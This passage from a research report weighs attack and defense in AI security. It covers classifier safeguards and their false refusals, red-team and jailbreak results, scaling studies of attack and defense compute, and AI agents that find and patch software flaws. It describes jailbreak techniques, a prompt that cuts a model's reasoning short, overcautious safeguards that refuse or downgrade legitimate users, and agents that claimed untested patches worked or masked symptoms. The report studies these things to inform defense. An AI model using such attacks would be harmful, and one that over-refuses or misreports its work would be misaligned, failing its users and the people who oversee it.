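In a month of ordinary traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second step, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A false alarm from the probe uses only some extra computation, and the user notices nothing unless the combined score is also high. The probe can therefore be much more sensitive than a filter that refuses requests by itself.

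The researchers tested four systems with paid red-teamers and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning jailbreaks that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Messages from red-teamers | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 messages | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
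| Exchange classifier alone | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The large reduction in cost is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the final system failed as often as the older one, red-teamers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 messages. If vulnerabilities occur independently, they would have about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The later tests also offered different rewards from the earlier ones, and the researchers had changed half of the questions.

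Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, but that result needs similar caution. Participants in the bounty program for the version with two classifiers in sequence also found none, yet outside experts broke that version, according to a footnote in the paper.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a very small refusal rate affects many people. Out of 100 million exchanges, a rate of 0.38% stops 380,000, and a rate of 0.05% stops 50,000. The prototype's rate of 44% would have stopped 44 million.

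Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, but this probably overstates the improvement. The 0.38% figure represents only about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older system on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of exchanges. By that comparison, refusals fell by just under a third. The two intermediate systems refused fewer exchanges than the final one.

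Most refusals will affect harmless users even if the system catches every attack, because attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million exchanges are real attacks and the system stops them all. Then 49,000 of the 50,000 refusals, or 98%, go to people with legitimate questions.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who these people are. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more for questions about chemistry. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model instead of refusing. Many of the flagged questions were about everyday matters such as symptoms and lab results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. A reduction this large suggests that the original settings had caused considerable trouble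 for harmless users.

### How both results can be right

Nasr and colleagues broke almost every defense they attacked, while Anthropic's final system withstood 1,700 hours of attacks. These findings are compatible, partly because the two groups defined success differently. In AgentDojo, an attacker succeeds by getting an agent to take one unwanted action. Anthropic's red-teamers had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. They got some harmful information but did not meet that standard.

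Anthropic's classifiers also had an easier task because they covered a narrow domain. Few people need detailed instructions for making weapons, so a classifier can block anything close to the subject without affecting most users. A filter for prompt injection has to recognize unwanted instructions on any topic, and the same sentence may be legitimate in one email and an attack in another. Davies reports a similar difference in chatbot tests, where jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find and those for other harmful content took about 10 minutes.

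Results also depended on the attackers' access and budget. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which show when an attempt nearly succeeds. Anthropic's classifiers do not give users such scores, though its red-teamers had other help, including sample questions and the grading criteria. Attackers can do better with more freedom, such as accounts exempt from bans. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack using such accounts had found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers. It advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

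Anthropic's final system also differs in that it combines several layers of defense. Adding layers doesn't always help, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several filters combined. Similar filters tend to miss the same attacks, but the probe and the exchange classifier make more independent mistakes. An attacker also has to overcome the model's own training to refuse.

Finally, a company that runs its own model can change the defense during an attack. Published defenses stay the same while researchers look for weaknesses, and so did Anthropic's classifiers during the public test. In normal operation, Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, ban them, and retrain the classifiers on their attempts. An attacker who needs hundreds of thousands of messages to find a jailbreak may be stopped before sending them all. This protects less against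 someone who already has a working jailbreak, because they need far fewer messages.

### What cybersecurity would require

Misuse is harder to prevent in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask models for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, and the difficult cases are in between. Breaking into a network may be a crime or a paid security test, depending on whether the owner agreed, and the request to the model may be identical. If 2 of every 100 people who send a particular request are attackers, blocking it stops 49 legitimate users for each attacker. A classifier given only the text of the request can't improve that ratio, however accurate it is.

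Anthropic currently keeps a wide safety margin by having its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. The safeguard works largely by withholding the newer model's additional ability from everyone, including defenders. In September 2026, Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1, although it causes fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of the highest severity.

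A safeguard would need information from outside the conversation, especially who the user is and which systems they have permission to test, to allow more defensive work without helping attackers. Anthropic says it will block high-risk requests, such as those for exploits, until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Monitoring across exchanges would also help, because an attacker can split an operation into steps that each look routine.

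The rules would also need frequent revision. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so what it tries to block changes whenever those models improve. Its draft severity scale for jailbreaks cites Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would now receive the lowest rating because every scanner detects the flaw.

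A more modest goal may be easier to reach. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's safeguards focus on making large-scale malicious use harder while still allowing everyday security work. Outsiders still need to be able to test the system that users get. After the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. Such tests should also measure how much legitimate security work the safeguards block, since a classifier that refused every cybersecurity request would stop the attacks but be useless to defenders.

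## What happens when both sides get more computing power and better models

A test of a safeguard sets particular attackers against one version of a defense, so the result can go out of date as computing gets cheaper and models improve for both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the offense-defense balance shifts when attackers and defenders both invest more, even if neither side's investment grows faster. They argue that this growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

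### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

A simple example is a defender who builds a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as effective.

They apply the same idea to zero-days. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D. If the two searches are independent, the defender has also found a share D/N of the attacker's flaws, so the attacker can expect to be left with this many zero-days:

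zero-days = A × (1 − D/N), for A and D up to N

The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw. R is the ratio D/A from the beginning of this report, so a higher R means an easier attack.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker who spends the same | Attacker's effort to get one zero-day | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
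| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

When attackers and defenders both search a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, and more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once both search a lot, the defender has repaired nearly everything the attacker finds. Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort, so they should also help attackers until defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems.

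In the model, the searches are independent, nobody adds new flaws, and each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if later flaws are harder to find or if both sides tend to find the same ones. Overlap helps the defender, and automated tools may increase it. New flaws are a more serious problem, because the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers add them.

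Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, though it could also arise without them. Two of the conditions are that the defender can stop an attack at any point it fully covers, and that it can eventually cover every point. Missile defense may not meet the second. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at every missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2.5 out of 10 but 25 out of 100. Growth on both sides then only helps the attacker, unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors that don't get in each other's way.

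It is unclear whether a developer can ever cover every point of attack on an AI model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token suffixes that an attacker could add to a prompt, so nobody can test them all. The developer has to hope that training on some attacks also protects against the rest.

### An experiment that scaled attack and defense together

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models resist attacks as attackers and defenders use more computing power. It tested ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an attack has worked. The models had to recognize spam, judge whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful or less harmful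 of two chatbot conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. Another test measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

Each attack added a short string of tokens to the end of the input. One tried random tokens. Another was the gradient-based search that Zou and colleagues used to find jailbreak suffixes, and a third, BEAST, built a suffix one token at a time without gradients.

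Larger models that had not been trained against attacks were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

More computing power helped attackers much more predictably. If p is the attack success rate and C is the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed this relation, in which c and a are constants for each model and task:

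p / (1 − p) = c × C^a

The left side is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker who spent four times as much would double the odds, raising a 2% success rate to about 4%, or a 50% rate to about 67%.

The researchers then used adversarial training on the classifiers, aiming, as with images, to prepare the model for the worst case. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 examples, added these to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. The attacks became stronger with each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved, whereas adversarial training on images had lowered it.

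### Doubling both budgets favored the attacker

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to this relation:

attack compute = k × (defense compute)^s

If s is 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. If s is below 1, the attacker's compute grows more slowly than the defender's. The value of s was below 1 at every model size in the study.

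If s = 0.6, a value invented for illustration, doubling the defense raises the attacker's cost by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. To double the attacker's cost, the defender has to spend about 3.2 times as much, and to raise it tenfold, about 46 times as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio R rises by about a third with every doubling of the defense and keeps rising, whereas in their model of zero-days it eventually falls.

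Howe and colleagues do not identify a reason for the low values of s, but the way they trained the models may be part of it. The training attacks got stronger, so each round took more compute than the one before. If a model can withstand attacks about as strong as those in its latest round, doubling the number of rounds more than doubles the defender's total compute but at most doubles the strength of attack that the model can withstand. The researchers also note that the gradient search uses a lot of compute to produce training examples. Methods that alter a model's internal features directly use less and might raise s.

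Attackers do not necessarily use less compute overall when s is low, because the defender trains the model once but the attacker has to compute a new attack for every input. At a 2% success rate, the attacker has to attack about 50 inputs on average to fool the model once.

### Larger models raised the attacker's costs

The constant k moved in the defender's favor as models grew. Larger models learned more from each attacked example, so they needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same protection. Larger Pythia models also took more steps to attack successfully, though this was not clearly true of Qwen2.5. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computing power than defending it.

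Some of this shift is arithmetic, because both sides have to run the model and a larger model takes more compute to run. If a model ten times as large needed the same number of training rounds and attack steps, both sides' compute would rise tenfold. With s = 0.6, k would then be about 2.5 times as high, even though neither side had gained anything. The defense total also leaves out the compute used to build the larger model in the first place. Better evidence for an advantage is that larger models needed fewer training rounds, but the models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones.

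The protection also depended on where the adversarial text appeared in the input. Training against the gradient attack worked well against the weaker BEAST attack, which also used suffixes. When the researchers inserted the text 90% of the way through the input, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

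All the training attacks had come at the end of the input, so the models may have learned to discount strange text only there. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models can cope with attacks that differ somewhat from those in training, but that a prefix was too different. They ran the prefix test only once because it took so much computing power, so its exact numbers are uncertain. But an attacker who can choose where to put the text would not need to use more computing power than the defender.

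### The cheapest attack sets the price

Increasing a model's size raises the computation needed for some attacks much more than for others. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured this for three Qwen2.5 chat models by counting the arithmetic operations an attacker needs, on average, before half of a set of harmful requests succeed. The table gives the counts in trillions.

| Weights in the model | Gradient search | Another model rewrites the request | Ready-made templates |
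|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

Between the smallest and largest models, the computing power needed for the gradient search rose 20-fold, while that needed for the templates rose only 2.8-fold. Attackers can choose their method, so the lowest figure in each row is the relevant one.

Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a bigger model, because the largest model has about 15 times as many weights as the smallest and takes about that much more computing power to run. The totals for the other two attacks also count a fixed-size model that judges whether each answer is harmful, which makes their increase look smaller. The success rates after ten attempts are easier to interpret. As the models got larger, these rates fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient search, but only from 99% to 94% for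 the templates, which take less computing power.

More training did not always increase the computation an attacker needed, either. Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The template attack needed 9.2 trillion operations against the version with no chat training and 52.4 trillion against the version trained on example conversations. That fell to 40.9 trillion after the model was trained on preferences, and to 25.7 trillion after it was then trained on tasks with checkable answers.

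Even safety training had mixed effects. A safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B took about 40% more computing power to jailbreak by rewriting requests than the original model did. But it was less resistant to the gradient search, which reached a 50% success rate against it and never reached that rate against the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the strings that a gradient search produces.

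These are all small open models, and attackers had only ten attempts, so the results are weak evidence of how hard it is to attack closed chatbots with separate classifiers. They do show why a developer should measure several kinds of attack before concluding that a bigger model or a new stage of training has made attacks harder.

### How far scale can take image classifiers

Researchers have studied adversarial training on images for longer, and there they can estimate where it leads. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of classifiers on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. They varied the size of the model, the number of artificial training images and the quality of those images, then fitted this formula to the loss under attack:

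loss = a/N^α + b/M^β + E

N is the number of weights and M is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the developer adds weights and images, but E does not. Better images lower both b and E.

Using the formula, the researchers found that the best earlier classifier was too large for the amount of data its developers had used. With the same computation, a model less than a third of the size did about one percentage point better. The researchers' best model used more computation and classified 73.71% of images correctly under attack, which is higher than any score on CodeSOTA's short list.

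The researchers forecast that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as they used for their best model. They calculated that 25,000 leading graphics processors would need about 3,000 years to do this. Buying more computing power alone would therefore be impractical, though better training methods could change the estimate.

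The 90% limit reflects a flaw in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best model and found that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Some of those clearly showed something else, although no pixel value had changed by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. People would also score about 90% on the whole test, assuming they recognized every image that the model did. Without the 727 images, the model's accuracy was 79.5% and the estimate for people was 96.5%. Classifiers are therefore somewhat closer to human performance than the usual score suggests, though a wide gap remains and three team members are a small sample of people.

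### Extra reasoning time as a defense

A defender can also spend computing power when a model is in use. Randomized smoothing does this by classifying many noisy copies of a picture. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer a more general way to do it, because a developer can run them for longer on any input.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect. In one group of tests, a model had to solve a math problem while ignoring a marked passage, which an attacker filled with text meant to produce a wrong answer. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell toward zero as the model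 reasoned longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained instructions meant to distract the model from a user's question. In some tests, a little extra reasoning at first made attacks more successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

Extra reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. The math tests had clear right answers, but rules about misuse leave room for interpretation. An automated attacker could usually rephrase a request so that a useful answer no longer clearly broke the rules, and its success rate did not fall when the model reasoned for longer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who, given more time, can apply a clear law more reliably but cannot fix a law with loopholes.

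Human red-teamers also had to work harder when the model reasoned more, though the improvement was uneven. Forty of them attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Doubling the attackers' work helps, but it would not stop a determined person.

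Attackers can adapt to this defense. The researchers found that a prompt could make o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which left it easier to fool, though a developer can detect this attack by watching for unusually short reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but only if the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust because it gave the attackers more text to exploit.

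Reasoning works best when added to adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust, and proposed that it helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. Training a model on attacks may therefore also increase the protection it gets from each second of reasoning. Adversarial training is a one-time expense, while longer reasoning makes every request more expensive, including harmless ones, though it usually improves the answers to those too.

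### Smarter attackers and smarter targets

Attackers can use better models as well as more computing power. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of language models in which one tried to jailbreak the other. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Models that scored higher on the social science part of a general knowledge test also tended to be more successful attackers, which suggests that persuasion matters as well as technical skill.

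If this pattern holds, the gap in ability between the attacker's and defender's models matters more than the ability of either, and equal progress on both sides would leave the balance roughly unchanged. An attacker limited to older or weaker models would fall behind. A developer who uses an older model to test a new one could also get a reassuring result that would not hold against an attacker whose model is as capable as the new one.

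Human attackers don't seem to face the same barrier. In the public red-teaming contest, Davies found that a model's capability, measured by its GPQA score, explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). This result may differ from Panfilov and colleagues' because people can learn from each failure and share what works, even when a model knows more science than they do.

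AI agents now improve attack algorithms, which could lower the cost of attacks faster than cheaper computing alone would. It is unclear whether they will help research on defenses as much. Attack research is easier to automate in one respect, because an agent can try an idea and see at once whether it fooled the model. An agent that designs defenses also has to show that they stop attacks nobody has tried and don't interfere with ordinary use. But a defender with access to a better attack can use it to test a model and produce training examples. If automated research made those examples much cheaper to produce, it could shift the exchange rate that Howe and colleagues measured in the defender's favor, though only for attacks that resemble the ones in training.

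## Finding software flaws in order to fix or to exploit them

An AI agent that looks for flaws in ordinary software is a language model connected to tools, such as code search and a way to run programs. It can try an idea and see at once whether it worked. As with fuzzing, attackers and defenders do the same work until the search confirms a flaw.

### From a suspicion to a confirmed flaw

Unlike a fuzzer, an agent reads the code first, as a human security researcher would. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 runs by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the successful ones followed a common pattern. The agent searches for the relevant code, works out what would trigger a flaw there, builds an input to trigger it, and runs the program on that input. If the flaw isn't triggered, the agent uses the result to revise the input. In one run, it took 23 steps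 to produce a malformed image file that triggered a flaw in image-processing software.

An AI agent looking for software flaws needs a reliable way to confirm that a flaw is real. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. Developers can build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and report the error when one occurs. Flaws in a program's logic, such as giving a user the wrong permissions, often don't cause a crash, so the agent needs another test for them.

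Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that AI models became practical for finding flaws once they could run tests. Its engineers had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws by reading code alone, but the models raised too many false alarms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a newer system in which agents write and run a test for each suspected flaw and dismiss those they can't reproduce. Many agents work in parallel, each on a different file. Engineers then remove duplicates, judge how serious each flaw is, write the fix and release it. They built the system on their existing fuzzing infrastructure and can switch to a better model when one appears. Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker could set up a similar search.

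### What an exploit and a patch each have to achieve

A crash rarely gives an attacker anything useful. The attacker still has to turn the flaw into control of the machine or access to its data, and may need to combine several flaws. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what a successful attack on a web page can reach. But researchers can clearly tell whether an AI agent's exploit has worked by hiding a secret in a test system and checking whether the agent reads it.

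A patch has to block every input that could trigger the flaw and leave the rest of the program working. Automatic tests can confirm that the original crash no longer occurs and that the program still passes its developers' checks, but they can't cover everything the program does.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how much such tests miss. They gave two agents 63 flaws to repair and inputs that triggered them. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. One agent's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found them wrong for 20 of those. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws and were wrong for 26 of them. Some patches hid the symptom, for instance by limiting how often a loop could repeat instead of correcting the error that made it endless. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but not another. One patch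 stopped a crash in image software but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Running both agents cost about $340, while checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks.

Defenders can repair a flaw without proving that anyone could exploit it, which saves them some work. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits. Its engineers assume that an attacker who tried hard enough could exploit any serious memory error, and they spend the time they save on finding and fixing more flaws.

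### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-controlled evidence on finding and fixing software flaws comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find.

Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. All 11 patches were for Java programs, although six of the real flaws were in C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. The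 systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but by either count a smaller share of the real ones.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a task could be proving a flaw, patching it, judging a report about it, or linking these results together, so $152 is not the price of a repaired flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure overstates the price of one repair, because it includes failures, duplicated work by seven teams and the search for real flaws. For someone who used only the best system, a repair would probably cost somewhere between the two figures.

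Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted flaws were to find. Under laboratory conditions, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, mainly because language models could work out complicated file formats and follow the program's logic. But two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the competition, and a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

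### Flaws in software that people use

Google's Big Sleep, an agent developed by its security researchers and Google DeepMind, found flaws outside a competition. In November 2024, Google announced that the agent had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that SQLite's developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. In July 2025, it announced another SQLite flaw, which it said had been known only to attackers and was at risk of being exploited. The agent's first public list, in August 2025, contained 20 flaws in open-source software. These cases show that an agent can help defenders act before an attack, but Google chose which successes to announce, so we can't tell from them how often Big Sleep fails.

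A much larger set of results followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organizations. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic announced that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. The results for Firefox are easier to assess because Mozilla fixed the flaws and published an account of them.

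Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in Firefox. An early version of Mythos Preview, a later model, then found 271, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that normal behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The 423 included those 271, another 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview, other models and older methods such as fuzzing.

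A flaw can be rated high even if it would not let an attacker take over a computer by itself. Many of the flaws would help only someone who had already broken into the sandboxed part of the browser. Mozilla's records also show the value of removing a whole class of flaws at once. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by altering certain shared objects in the browser's code, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. The agents tried many times to escape the same way and failed.

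More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. The work continued after April, and by November the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026) in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. AI had made the flaws much easier to find, but people still had to do much of the fixing.

### How much of the gain came from the model

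In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Only one of the benchmarks explicitly measured defense, so the review provides evidence of a jump in exploitation but little evidence about patching.

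The evidence on discovery was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to use its models, and an organization that searches far more code will find more flaws even with an older model. To separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of more searching, someone would have to give the older and newer models the same code and budget.

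The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Those improvements still matter a great deal to a team that has to read every report.

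A startup called AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE gave the models only short passages of relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in whole programs. Someone could split a program into short passages and show each to a small model, but that would work only if the model rarely raised false alarms. If a program had 100,000 functions and the model wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, its users would have to check about 5,000 false alarms. The AISLE result suggests that small models could be useful within a larger system, but it doesn't suggest that they can replace one.

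Newer models have continued both kinds of work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more Firefox flaws and suggested fixes to Mozilla. The model also reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and built 948 working exploits that gave a user more privileges than they should have.

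### Benchmarks that score both sides

Companies' announcements rarely allow a comparison of attack and defense, because the companies don't test both on the same flaws. *BountyBench* (2025) tested both on 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Outside researchers had originally earned between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. An agent had up to three attempts to find a flaw without being told about it, or to exploit or patch one from a description.

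The best rates were 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for patching them, each achieved by a different agent or by agents that tied. Three commercial coding agents patched 87.5% to 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5% to 57.5%. The agents had been told what to patch, so these results are less encouraging for defenders than they look. There were only 40 flaws, so each one changes a score by 2.5 percentage points.

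*CyberGym-E2E* is much larger, with 920 past memory flaws from 139 open-source projects. In one version, an agent receives an input that crashes the program, along with the crash report, and only has to write the patch. In the harder version, the agent receives only the code and has to find a flaw, show that it causes a crash, and patch it without breaking the program's tests. Except in the last row of the table, each attempt had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes.

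| Model | Patched a flaw it was shown | Found a flaw and caused a crash | Found and patched a flaw | Patch also stopped the known crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Finding flaws was the main difficulty, since GPT-5.4 produced an acceptable patch for about 97% of the flaws it found. Models also improved quickly. The best earlier model had found and patched a flaw in only 22.6% of an initial set of 615 tasks. Removing the cost limit raised Opus 4.6's success rate from 37.9% to 62.6% of tasks, so a defender with a small budget may miss flaws that a better-funded attacker can find with the same model.

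The results don't measure how well the models attack, because a crash is not a working exploit. They also probably overstate how well the models defend. Shi and colleagues noticed that a small fraction of the patches passed every check but only blocked the crash without fixing the underlying error. Agents in failed runs sometimes claimed that a patch worked without testing it. Zhang and colleagues found many more wrong patches, but they used an older model and human reviewers. Until someone reviews the newer models' patches by hand, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from easier grading.

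### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is optimistic about the growing number of finds. It argues that attackers have long had an advantage because human experts could find flaws that automated tools could not. An attacker could put months of expert work into finding a single flaw, while defenders could not search all their code that way. If machines can find everything a human can, discovery takes little effort for defenders too. Since "the defects are finite", defenders could eventually find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model offers the same hope, as defenders in it gain the advantage once they have repaired most of the flaws.

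In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) doubted that finding flaws was worth the effort. Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the same one, which is unlikely when a program has a great many flaws and each searcher finds only a few. Repairs would still help if they noticeably reduced the total number of flaws, but then new finds should become rarer as a program ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in records of flaws in several operating systems and found no clear evidence of one. Announcing each fix also helped attackers by revealing flaws that remained on machines people had not yet updated.

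The argument depends on how often two parties find the same flaw, which researchers later measured. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organization RAND, covered more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. They estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, published the same year by Herr, Schneier and Morris, covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software. They estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

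The estimates probably differ because they draw on different data. The owners of a private collection want flaws that others are unlikely to find, while public bug reports come from many people searching popular programs, often with similar tools. Both rates are low enough to support Rescorla's doubt as it applies to a single repair. Even at 20%, four out of five flaws in an attacker's collection would remain unknown to anyone else after a year.

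### What the finds of 2026 change

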